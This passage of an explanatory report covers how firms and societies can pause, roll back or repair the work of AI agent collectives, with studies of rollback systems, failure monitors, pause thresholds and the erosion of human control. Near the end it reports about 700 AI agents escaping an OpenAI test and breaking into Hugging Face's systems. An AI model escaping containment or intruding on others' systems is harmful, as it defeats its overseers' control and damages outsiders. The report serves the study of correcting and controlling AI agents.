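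The main trials used two small language models, though Sah and colleagues found that commercial models showed a similar gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. They also list faults that occur during compensation, like the one at the Berlin hotel, but they tested only faults in the original action.

### Recovery systems for AI agents

Chang and Geng's system keeps a record, outside the language model, of what the agents have done, which steps depend on which, and how to compensate for each step. They tested it on four planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding. In one problem, an accident at 1 p.m. triples travel times around the airport. In response, the model DeepSeek R1 planned for a guest, Pat, to leave for the airport just after 1 p.m., although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. The external record guards against this kind of mistake because the model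 can't rewrite it.

Chang and Geng conclude that only their system handled the accident correctly, but OpenAI's o1 also produced a plan that got everyone to the wedding on time. Their evidence consists of individual plans, not success rates. The tests involved no real bookings, so they can't show how well the compensating steps would work.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested undo on running software. Its agents repair faults in cloud services, in attempts of up to 20 commands. During each attempt, the system records the state of anything an agent changes, as it was before the change. It then scores the service's condition based on alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. If the score is worse than before the attempt, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the most recent. This is possible only because the system prevents agents from taking actions that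 can't be undone. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, the system moves it to a backup instead.

With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, STRATUS repaired nine of 13 faults in a simulated cloud service. It repaired only two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could try again but not undo its failed attempts. Undo therefore accounted for most of the improvement, presumably because each failed repair had left the service harder to fix. STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in a second test, but eight of those solutions relied on the faults disappearing after a restart, and many real faults would come back.

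STRATUS restores the service's settings but can't undo what customers experienced. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises the severity score from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The other agents never see the score of 30, but customers' requests may have failed in the meantime. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interactions with outside systems may need more elaborate compensation.

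*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent decides when to return to an earlier point. The system saves the agent's context and the files in its working folder each time the model makes a decision. An agent that is not making progress picks an earlier point, writes a note about what went wrong, and resumes from there with the note. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2 to 87.8 per cent.

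Rewinding only some of this can be worse than not rewinding at all. The success rate fell to 43.9 per cent when the system restored the agent's context but left the files as they were, probably because the agent was then wrong about what its files contained. The success rate was 51.2 per cent without the notes, since agents could repeat the same mistakes. After each submission, an automatic checker also described the first requirement the agents had not met, which is help they would rarely get in an office.

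AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or anything an outside service has done. An agent restored to a point before a payment may therefore make the payment again.

Sometimes a system should not roll back a step even though it could. *DART* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of an assistant that proposes meeting times in one step and sends invitations in the next. If the proposal turns out to rely on an out-of-date calendar, the assistant could easily redo it, but the invitations would still show a time that may not be on the new list. DART allows a rollback only if no finished later step has used the result and its rules permit reversing the effects. Otherwise, it restarts the whole task.

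In 47 attempted recoveries across five kinds of task, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12. An audit found no unsafe rollback among the 35 and no mistaken block among the 12. These results are good, but the test was small. Even if one in twelve of the rollbacks DART allows were unsafe, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 35. The rollbacks also saved a lot of work. In one form-filling task, DART repeated one step, while starting again meant repeating 29.

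Starting again is not safe for every real task, although Yang and colleagues describe it as always safe but wasteful. An assistant that started again after sending invitations might send everyone a second one. DART also relies on people to specify in advance where each step ends and which effects it may reverse. It responds only to visible failures, such as a tool that returns an error. The heater firm's forecast of 50,000 was a valid number, so it would not have triggered a recovery.

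Few systems offer any kind of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information, and only 27, about 6 per cent of the total, exposed any rollback mechanism. The 27 include ways to restore an agent's stored information, to compensate for half-finished tasks, and to reverse outside effects such as payments. Ding and colleagues call this last kind rarer still. Their collection also contains benchmarks and surveys, so it can't show what share of commercial agents have an undo function, but it does show that researchers have paid far more attention to retrieval than to rollback.

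A recovery system also has to survive the fault it is meant to repair. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes a system that kept its tools, sessions and recovery records inside one program. In a test, the system lost every session in which a fault occurred. PocketOS had a similar problem when one command deleted its database and the backups stored beside it.

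### Undoing one agent's work among many

STRATUS lets only one agent change the service at a time, so no other agent can build on an unfinished repair. But this brings back the waiting that sagas were meant to avoid. Limiting each repair to 20 commands keeps the wait short when there are few agents. If 100 agents each needed a minute to make their changes, though, the last would wait 99 minutes.

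Without a lock, agents can use one another's results before those results are final. Suppose the heater firm has a parts budget of £20,000. One agent spends £12,000 and another spends £5,000, which leaves £3,000. The first agent's purchase then falls through and the supplier refunds the money. If the agent restores the balance it saved before buying, the budget returns to £20,000 and no longer reflects the second agent's purchase. Adding £12,000 to the current balance instead gives the correct figure, £15,000.

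Compensation can also fail when other agents are active. Suppose an agent cancels an order and adds the £12,000 refund to an empty budget. A second agent spends £10,000 of it. The first agent then discovers that it cancelled the wrong order and tries to place it again, but only £2,000 is left. The firm could cancel the second agent's purchase and anything that relied on it, but that risks a domino effect like the one among programs that exchange messages.

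*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that follows it into every system it touches. To abort a task, the firm could then look up all the changes made under that task's identifier and reverse only those. It would restore a saved version where the system keeps versions and make a compensating change where it doesn't. This would have helped the firm separate one agent's spending from another's in the £20,000 budget, but it would not have brought back the £10,000. The proposal leaves open when to roll a task back and when to let an agent repair the damage itself.

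Agents also make copies of what they learn, so a mistake can survive in a summary, a saved plan or a permission that an agent granted because of it, even after someone corrects the original record. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone reporting a recovery state which later results they have repaired and tested, and which they could not reach. The heater firm's report might list the forecast, the ledger and the six orders as corrected, and what the retailers told their customers as unknown.

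### Reversals that need another organisation's consent

An identifier is little use if the other party ignores it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents run by one organisation, agents run by several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. Only an organisation that runs every agent can control the whole system on its own.

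The chance of a complete reversal falls as more organisations have to agree to it. If five firms must all agree to cancel, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 59 per cent. A partial reversal can be worse than none. If the lorry firm agrees to cancel and the supplier refuses, the heater firm will still have parts to collect but no lorry to collect them.

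One solution is to ask every firm for a provisional promise and cancel only once all have agreed. But the other firms have to stand by their promises while the heater firm waits for the slowest reply. Chang and Geng chose sagas over this kind of arrangement partly because agents can get stuck waiting.

Cancellation terms are easier to agree on before anything goes wrong. Contracts with a fixed penalty for leaving, like those Sandholm and Lesser proposed, remove the need to negotiate over the price. For AI agents, a contract would also have to specify which message cancels an order, how the other side's agent confirms it, and what happens if no confirmation arrives. The supplier may have ordered steel to fill the heater firm's order, so it can offer cheap cancellation only if it has similar terms with its own suppliers.

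### Holding actions back

It is often cheaper to delay an action than to reverse it. The table shows how the heater firm could do this.

| Method | What the heater firm would do | Cost in speed | Cost in human attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | Keep all six orders as drafts, then check and send them together | The first order waits for the last, and all wait for the check | One review for the whole batch |
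| Escrow | Have a third party hold the deposits for two days | Suppliers may wait for the money before starting work | Someone has to agree the terms and settle disputes |
| Spending limit | Let all the agents together commit no more than £30,000 a day | None below the limit, but large purchases wait | Someone has to judge requests to exceed the limit |
| Delay window | Hold each order for six hours, during which staff can cancel it | Six hours for every order, right or wrong | None for the delay itself, but someone has to look for mistakes |
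| Approval | Have a person approve each deposit | Minutes if someone is free, or until morning if not | A few minutes for each deposit |

Software can apply many of these rules almost instantly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a control system that can pause an agent's action, pass it to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the action, postpone it until some condition is met, or roll it back. In tests of the core software, each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with working agents, but waiting for the person or the condition will clearly be the slow part.

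A limit of £30,000 would have let through two of the £12,000 deposits and held back the other four, so the firm would have risked £24,000 instead of £72,000. The limit has to cover all the agents together, because ten agents with separate limits of £30,000 could spend £300,000 in a day. The limit should count orders as well as payments, because the firm may owe a cancellation fee before any money has left its account.

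Escrow is harder to get right, because a deposit that the heater firm can withdraw for any reason no longer protects the supplier. The two firms could agree on narrower grounds for withdrawal, such as an order more than three times as large as any in the past five years. The supplier could then start ordinary orders at once and wait two days only when those grounds apply.

The right length for a delay window depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. Suppose the firm's staff find half of the remaining errors every six hours. A six-hour window then catches 50 per cent of them, a twelve-hour window 75 per cent, and a full day about 94 per cent. Each extra six hours catches fewer errors than the six before. Delays also add up when actions happen in sequence. If the order, the deposit, the lorry and the announcement each wait six hours in turn, the launch is a day late. Holding only the order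 would give staff a chance to catch the wrong forecast before anyone outside the firm acted on it.

Approval takes the most human attention, so it is best kept for actions that are hard to reverse. If the agents take 1,000 actions a day and each approval takes five minutes, approving everything takes 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. If only 20 of the actions are hard to reverse, approving those takes an hour and 40 minutes. But the firm has to identify those 20 correctly, and the disagreements over how to classify software tools suggest this is not easy. Approval also doesn't guarantee a careful check, since three people approved Citibank's $894 million mistake.

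As in a halt, the firm should exempt cancellations from all these delays.

### Can AI make repair cheap?

Agents may add to the damage, but they can also help repair it. IBM Research's *Teams of agents can take the headaches — and potential costs — out of finding IT bugs* describes Project ALICE, a group of agents that investigate software faults so that engineers don't spend hours searching through logs. In its main test, STRATUS took about 13 and a half minutes and cost an average of 88 cents per fault. If repair becomes that cheap, a firm might reasonably accept more mistakes in exchange for faster work.

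This is a good argument for faults inside a firm's own systems, but it is much weaker for the heater firm. The error costs that firm £150,000 after a day, and only £20,000 of that is for stopping the agents and tracing and repairing the damage inside the firm. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the firm would still face £130,000 in compensation and remaining harm.

AI could reduce some of that too. An agent could write to every retailer within minutes, look for another buyer for the parts, or persuade a supplier to put part of the deposit towards a later order. But the supplier can still refuse, and an agent can't uncut the metal or give the retailers back the time they spent on the advertising.

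The firm would save far more by using AI to find the error sooner. If an agent compared each new forecast with last year's sales and caught the extra zero within an hour, the error would cost £6,000 instead of £150,000. But if the firm also used AI to speed up its purchasing, and the agents could pay all six deposits and send the announcement within ten minutes, an hourly check would come too late.

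Repair agents also make mistakes. STRATUS identified the underlying cause in only nine of 26 test problems. It can sometimes repair a fault without knowing the cause, though, and newer models would probably do better. Attempts at recovery also fell short in the 95 annotated runs, all of which had failed. A repair agent needs permission to change the same systems and contact the same suppliers as the agents it is correcting. If it cancels the wrong order, the supplier may give the heater firm's place in its schedule to another customer.

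## When should a collective be paused, repaired or left to continue?

Stopping the agents costs money, and trying to repair a mistake can make things worse. Someone who suspects a mistake therefore has to choose between stopping the agents immediately, investigating while they work, and leaving them alone. Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, between taking an irreversible step and waiting to learn more.

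### What waiting is worth

If an action is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 80, acting now gains 10 on average. Waiting loses 5 but reveals which result to expect, so anyone who learns that the action would lose 80 can decline to act. Waiting therefore gains 45 on average, which is half of 100, less the 5 lost by waiting.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher applied this reasoning to wild land. A developer can build on a preserved valley later, but nobody can restore the valley once it has been built on. Comparing only the average benefits of building and preserving favours building too often, because it leaves out the chance to decide later with better information. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to company investments. A firm that builds a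 factory today gives up the option of deciding later, and should count that loss as part of the factory's cost.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two theories use the same formula. It is the average result of choosing after the news arrives minus the result of the best choice made without it, which in the example is 50 minus 10, or 40. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguished what the two versions measure. The environmental version measures the value of learning to someone who is waiting anyway, which is 40 here. Dixit and Pindyck's version measures the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 35 after subtracting the 5 lost by waiting.

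Waiting helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. If the chance of news were only one in eight, and the action went ahead whenever none came, waiting would be worth 10, the same as acting now.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies these theories to irreversible actions that AI systems take on computers, such as executing a trade. Li argues that systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early. This is true if a system compares acting now only with never acting, but if it can also choose to wait, the same calculation favours waiting by 45 to 10. Agents should therefore be given the option to wait, but they can still maximise expected value.

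Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses climate policy as an example. Postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. The heater firm faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since suppliers cut more metal while it investigates. The chapter also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. A firm should likewise start with decent estimates of what its mistakes would cost.

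Waiting matters less when mistakes are cheap to reverse. If the firm can cancel a bad result for a fee, acting now is worth 50 minus half the fee, so it is better than waiting only if the fee is below 10. In general, waiting is better when the chance of a bad result, multiplied by the cost of reversing it, exceeds the cost of waiting.

### A rule for pausing

The same comparison gives a simple rule for agents that are already running. As an illustration, pause them when

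chance of error × reversal cost added per hour > cost of an idle hour

The heater firm's reversal cost rose from £6,000 after one hour to £150,000 after a day, or by about £6,300 an hour. If idle agents cost the firm £500 an hour, it should pause them whenever the chance of an error is above 8 per cent, so pausing can be right even when the agents are probably fine.

The calculation should include only the costs that a halt would prevent. If a third of the increase comes from suppliers who would go on cutting metal anyway, a halt prevents about £4,200 an hour, and the threshold rises to 12 per cent. The threshold also differs between agents. An agent that pays deposits should stop on a weak suspicion, but one that only drafts announcements can keep working under strong suspicion because it adds almost nothing to the reversal cost.

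Mathematicians have solved a related problem exactly. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes Shiryaev's version, in which something goes wrong at an unknown moment and an observer has to decide when to raise the alarm, aiming for few false alarms and a short delay. If the trouble has the same chance of starting at each step until it starts, the best policy is to raise the alarm once the probability that it has begun passes a fixed threshold. This supports using a threshold, but the figure of 8 per cent depends on the invented costs.

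### False alarms and harmful interventions

An alarm is stronger evidence of an error when false alarms are rare. Suppose one batch of orders in 100 contains a serious error, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the faulty batches and 5 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 batches, it will flag nine faulty ones and about 50 sound ones. An alarm then means a 15 per cent chance of error, which is enough to justify a pause. If the monitor flagged 15 per cent of the sound batches, an alarm would mean a chance of less than 6 per cent, and the firm should let the agents continue. Pausing and continuing break even when the monitor flags about 10.5 per cent of the sound batches.

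Some systems can tolerate far fewer false alarms. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms whose controllers could stop, reset and try again when a monitor predicted failure. It counted each reset as equal to ten typical successful attempts. In the two main tests, 86 and 89 per cent of attempts would have succeeded without help. A failing attempt would need a reset eventually, so stopping it early saved only the rest of its running time. Even a monitor that spotted every failure at the start would be worth using only if it interrupted no more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of the good attempts. For one real monitor, the limit in the first test was 1 per cent, but it interrupted 7 per cent, so it would have been better never to intervene. The heater firm can tolerate more false alarms because an error it misses costs far more than an hour's pause.

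An accurate alarm may also come too late, or there may be no good response to it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted the robot from each saved point in 66 failed attempts. In only 14 attempts, they found a point from which simply carrying on met their test of at least an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a fixed recovery manoeuvre, such as letting go of the object and backing away.

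Interventions can also spoil work that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used a small AI model to predict when an agent was about to fail. The system then either undid the agent's last step or warned it. Let r be the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues and d the share of succeeding tasks that it ruins. Intervening helps only if the agent's usual failure rate is above

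d / (r + d)

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, warnings rescued about 12 per cent of runs that would have failed (r) and derailed about 56 per cent of runs that would have succeeded (d). Warnings would therefore help only if the agent was failing more than 82 per cent of the time. It was failing 89 per cent of the time, and in the full test the warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. On question-answering tasks, which agents completed more often than not, the same monitor never helped and lowered one agent's success rate by at least 25 percentage points. The monitor's predictions on these tasks were very accurate, so the harm came from how agents reacted to being interrupted.

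An accurate estimate of the chance of failure isn't enough to choose the best response. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs up to a certain point and then tried each possible response. Among the situations with the highest predicted risk, handing over to an expert was best in 46 per cent, while giving up was best in the 48 per cent where the expert could no longer save the task. Monitors trained to predict the benefit of intervening made much better choices than monitors trained to predict failure. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of intervening handed over less often than one that responded to risk alone (35 against 48 per cent), and more of its tasks succeeded (45 against 37 per cent).

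### When diagnosis is slow

If both costs in the pausing rule grow steadily, the length of the investigation doesn't affect whether pausing is cheaper, because both costs rise in proportion to it. But halts usually have a fixed cost too. Suppose the chance of error is 15 per cent, so that letting the agents run costs an average of £945 an hour. Suppose also that restarting them costs £1,000, because staff have to check the tasks that have piled up. For a one-hour investigation, running costs £945 and pausing costs £1,500, including the restart. For a five-hour investigation, running costs £4,725 and pausing costs £3,500. With these figures, the firm should let the agents work during a quick check and halt them for a long one.

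Each idle hour can also cost more as a halt goes on. Once the factory runs out of ordinary parts, an idle hour might cost £2,000 instead of £500, and the chance of error needed to justify staying paused rises to 32 per cent. The chance of error also changes with what staff find. If they have searched half of the places where an error could be and found nothing, a 15 per cent chance falls to about 8 per cent. The firm should therefore apply the rule again every hour or two during a halt. If it waits for certainty, it may pay for many idle hours that the remaining risk doesn't justify.

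Finding the error can take a long time because the record of agents' actions is long and tangled. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested ways of using AI models to find the decisive error in failed runs by groups of agents. One of its collections has 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Its method starts from the final result and traces back through the handoffs between agents, so the model reads closely only the steps that led to that result. The improvement was mainly in how much text the method used. In the four main tests, it used 66 to 90 per cent less than the most accurate rival method, but named the exact step only about 2 to 3 percentage points more often.

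*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method it compared was markedly worse at finding the faulty step than at finding the faulty agent. A firm may therefore know which agent to stop well before it knows which action to reverse. In the meantime, it could restart the other agents, as long as they haven't used the suspected agent's results.

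### Repair, replan or abandon

Once the firm knows what is broken, it has to decide what to do about the plan. Tewari compares three responses: repairing the broken part and keeping the rest, replanning from scratch, and abandoning the goal for an alternative, such as handing the problem to a person.

Whether to pause a collective, repair it or let it continue depends on two quantities. The first is the share of the plan's remaining actions that the damage affects, which tends to be larger in plans made of long chains of actions. The second is the burden that each changed action places on everyone relying on the old plan.

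Tewari illustrates the model with a plan of 30 actions, where the best fresh plan is worth 40 before costs. Replanning costs 3 and changes 24 actions at any depth. At depth d, repair costs 6d^1.2, lowers the plan's value by 8d^1.5 and changes 7.5d actions. The table, calculated from these values, shows how much of the 40 each response loses.

| Depth of damage | Repair, changes free | Replan, changes free | Repair, price 0.25 | Replan, price 0.25 |
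|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 3 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 3 | 6.4 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10.3 | 3 | 11.8 | 9 |

When there is no penalty for changing the plan, replanning becomes better than repair at a damage depth of about 0.32. A penalty of 0.25 per change, less than 1 per cent of the plan's value, roughly doubles that threshold to about 0.65. If the penalty is above about 0.67 per change, repair is better at every depth, even when nothing in the old plan still works.

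Giving up may be better than either repairing or replanning. If the alternative is worth 30, giving up loses 10. Replanning loses more than that once the price passes 0.29, so above that price the agent should never replan. At a price of 0.67, for example, it should repair damage up to a depth of about 0.60 and give up on anything deeper.

AI is making new plans very easy to produce. If replanning and the changes it brings carried no charge, the best policy in the model would be to replace the plan after every disturbance. With a charge of 0.25 per change, repair would still be better up to a depth of about 0.48, even if replanning carried no charge. An agent that ignores the charge for changes will keep rewriting plans that other people have built on. Tewari therefore recommends charging agents for each change they make.

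Measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose changes are free and the depth of the damage is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. Replanning without measuring gives a loss of 3. An agent that measures first will repair the shallow damage and replan after the deep damage, for an average loss of 2.3, so the measurement is worth about 0.7. But if the depth is either 0.5 or 0.8, the agent should replan in both cases, and any resources it spends on measuring are wasted.

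The thresholds come from values that Tewari chose to illustrate the model. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the trade-off itself. They gave several programs travel plans that had become impossible, for example because an airline had cancelled a flight. The table compares a repair program that used no language model with the best replanner, which combined a language model and a mathematical solver.

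| Disruption | Method | Success rate | Average changes per success | Original plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cancellation or closure | Replan | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| | Repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Two or three at once | Replan | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| | Repair | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |

With one disruption, the success rates were almost equal, so repair was better for anyone who wanted to keep their bookings. With several disruptions, the replanner succeeded more often but changed four times as much. If a successful trip is worth £1,000 and a failed one nothing, the replanner's four extra successes in every 100 trips are worth £4,000. Over the same 100 trips it also makes about 645 more changes, so repair is the better choice if each change costs more than about £6.

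The pattern fits Tewari's model, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of replanning. The replanner had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, and one that tried to might have kept many more bookings. The trips with several disruptions also weren't matched in difficulty to the others.

Repeated repairs can do harm. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that check a plan, repair it and check again. If both the checks and the repairs are unreliable, a repair can break a correct plan, and the share of plans that pass the check can keep rising while the share that are correct falls. In a deliberately difficult test on school mathematics problems, using a rule for when to stop raised the share of correct final answers by 60.6 percentage points compared with always making five rounds of repairs. The rule used less than one round on average.

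### Keeping a plan nobody would choose afresh

It can also be right to leave a flawed plan alone. Suppose a delivery route has two days left to run, its flaws cost £60 a day, and fixing them costs £100. If nothing else changes, the firm should fix the route, because this saves £120. But if there is an even chance that a road closure will spoil tomorrow's route whether or not the firm fixes it, the fix saves only £90 on average. The firm should then keep the route, even though it would not choose that route if it were starting again.

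The calculation includes only future costs, so this persistence is not the sunk-cost fallacy. Tewari proves that some persistence of this kind is best whenever every revision costs something and the goal is still worth pursuing. In a version of the model with no fixed end, for 22 of 25 sets of values, more frequent disruptions made the agent more tolerant of flaws, whereas the natural reaction to a run of disruptions is to revise the plan each time.

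Repairs can also make the plan harder to run, much as quick fixes do in software. Tewari calls this patch debt. Suppose a patch costs £200, a rebuild costs £2,000, a disruption comes every ten weeks, and each patch adds £20 a week to running costs until the next rebuild. Rebuilding every time costs £2,000 per disruption. Patching after three disruptions and rebuilding after the fourth lowers the average to £950 per disruption, the lowest of any regular cycle. A firm that never rebuilt would be paying an extra £1,000 a week in running costs after 50 disruptions.

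If patches eventually stop adding to running costs, it can be best to keep patching indefinitely. Some repairs also simplify a plan and make it easier to run, but the model doesn't include these.

All of these results come from a model, and nobody has tested the thresholds on deployed agents. The model also leaves out strategic behaviour by treating the price of a change as given. In practice, a supplier could exaggerate that price to keep an order from being cancelled. An agent could also announce its plan early so that others would come to depend on it, making the plan expensive to change.

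### Who pays for the decision

So far, the person deciding whether to pause has counted every cost, but in practice that person may bear only some of them. The £6,300 an hour in the heater example is the firm's own loss. If outsiders lose another £6,300 an hour and the firm never compensates them, the firm will wait until the chance of error reaches 8 per cent before pausing, although the right threshold for everyone together is 4 per cent. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* describes the same bias in a model of land development, where private investors build more than is best for society.

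Sharing the losses makes the bias worse. Suppose ten firms' agents trade in one marketplace, and any firm could stop an error spreading by pausing its own agents. If that firm pays the full cost of the pause but would bear only a tenth of the losses the pause prevents, its threshold for pausing is ten times too high. With the heater firm's figures, it would wait until an error was 80 per cent likely.

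The opposite can happen when the person ordering a halt doesn't pay for the idle time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and didn't fully restore access until 1 July. The government may have had good reasons, but the company and its customers bore most of the cost of the interruption.

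People harmed by an AI system often can't stop it. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI and found that in about 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the system. In cases where someone could in principle have stopped it, people mostly lacked the legal authority when the harm was economic or social, and the technical means when the harm was physical or involved AI agents.

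Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was one victim that could stop an intrusion itself. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into its systems. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were, so it could not have asked their owner for permission first. OpenAI traced the agents to its own test four days later.

Perez proposes emergency powers to order a halt, and a duty on companies to make sure their agents can be stopped. Making firms pay for outsiders' losses would also help, because the heater firm would then have a reason to pause at 4 per cent instead of 8. But authority to stop something isn't always enough. Perez describes a man who became trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, passengers walked past a stop button that any of them could have pressed, and the man later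 died.

People may hesitate even longer if they expect to be blamed for stopping a system that was working. The heater firm should pause its agents when the chance of error is 15 per cent, even though nothing will be wrong in 85 out of 100 such cases. If a manager treats each of those pauses as a mistake, staff will learn to wait until they are nearly certain, and by then the suppliers may have finished cutting the metal.

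## Could correction become impossible for a whole society?

The heater firm can pause its ten agents for £500 an hour because its staff still know how to order parts. If they forgot how, and an idle hour came to cost £7,000, that would be more than the roughly £6,300 an hour that the agents' mistake adds to the reversal cost. The firm could still switch its agents off, but it would lose money by doing so, even if everyone knew about the mistake.

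Some researchers fear that a whole society could become unable to correct the actions of autonomous agents. In most versions of the argument, correction becomes so burdensome that nobody attempts it. In some, people also lose the power to try.

### From costly to impossible

The argument is that services come to rely on agents, and people then lose the skills and alternatives they would need to manage without them. Stopping the agents would therefore do immediate harm, and those who benefit from the agents would resist any attempt to stop them.

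There is some evidence that the first step, reliance on AI, is beginning. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to managing power grids, transport and communications in the United States. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. However, people who supervise agents may still be able to do the work themselves.

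The dependence is mutual, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If operators ever needed AI to restart a grid after a blackout like Spain's, the data centres running it might have no power.

The second step rests more on theory. In an economic model described by MIT, people who get accurate answers from AI agents make less effort to learn, and their shared knowledge shrinks. People can be better off overall with moderately accurate agents but are worse off with very accurate ones. The model also has a tipping point for shared knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

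A tipping point could arise through the gradual loss of a skill. Suppose a firm has 100 dispatchers who can plan deliveries by hand. Each year a tenth of those remaining leave, and nobody replaces them because agents now do the planning. The number remaining first falls below 20 after 16 years. If it takes 20 to run the school that trains new dispatchers, the firm could rebuild the skill fairly easily in year 15 but not in year 16. Deliveries would run normally in both years, so nobody would notice the change.

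Evidence for the third step comes from past interruptions, which varied greatly in the harm they caused. When Anthropic withdrew two of its models in June 2026, customers lost time but could turn to other models. The Spanish blackout stopped ordinary life for more than 50 million people. Pendleton and colleagues draw a similar contrast between an AI failure at a bank, which might produce an unneeded fraud alert, and one at a water company, which might cut off the water supply.

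The fourth step has happened with older technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with a stake in a technology form around it and obstruct later attempts to control it. But a government can sometimes buy them off, as New York State did with the company behind the Shoreham nuclear plant.

There is therefore some evidence for each step, but no society has gone through all four with AI agents. One step also does not inevitably lead to the next, since a firm that relies on agents can pay to keep its dispatchers in practice.

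### Why the harm becomes clear so late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why societies often act too late. Early on, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

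Waiting helps less with AI agents than it did with Arrow and Fisher's valley, where a developer could learn while the land stayed wild. People discover many of a technology's harms only by using it widely, so a society may learn little about AI agents until it already depends on them. Small trials help, but some faults appear only in large systems, as researchers found with rollback in simulations.

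Collingridge's remedies were mostly ways to make later correction easier, such as keeping several options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. If a city's ten districts use different suppliers' dispatch agents, the city can replace one district's agents and see what happens, whereas with a single system it may have to replace everything at once. But ten contracts would probably cost more to run, and the city would pay the difference every year for a benefit it might never need.

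### Measuring who decides

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to track how much control people have over collective decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

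On a board of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Members of the board | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Four people, one AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Three people, two AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people, three AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

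Each row differs from the one before by a single seat, but the first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. After the third replacement, people can no longer decide anything without an AI's vote.

Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. A second route, human disenfranchisement, leaves fewer people in decision-making roles. The third is agenda control, in which an AI system shapes the options that people see. If an AI picks two proposals out of twenty and five people vote on them, humans cast every vote, but they cannot choose any of the other eighteen proposals. Counting seats would not reveal this, so someone also has to check who selects the proposals.

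In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. For example, if the board's rules let two AI systems settle everything by agreeing with each other, the two systems would also decide whether to change those rules, so the people on the board could not vote to take back control.

That makes the loss irreversible within the rules, but not necessarily in practice. A dictatorship with no AI meets the same condition, because one person decides everything, yet people have overthrown dictators. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives two further reasons why people might not recover control. They might lack the skills to use it, and removing AI from many decision-making bodies would be costly and complex. A count of coalitions leaves out both reasons, though they matter a great deal to the argument.

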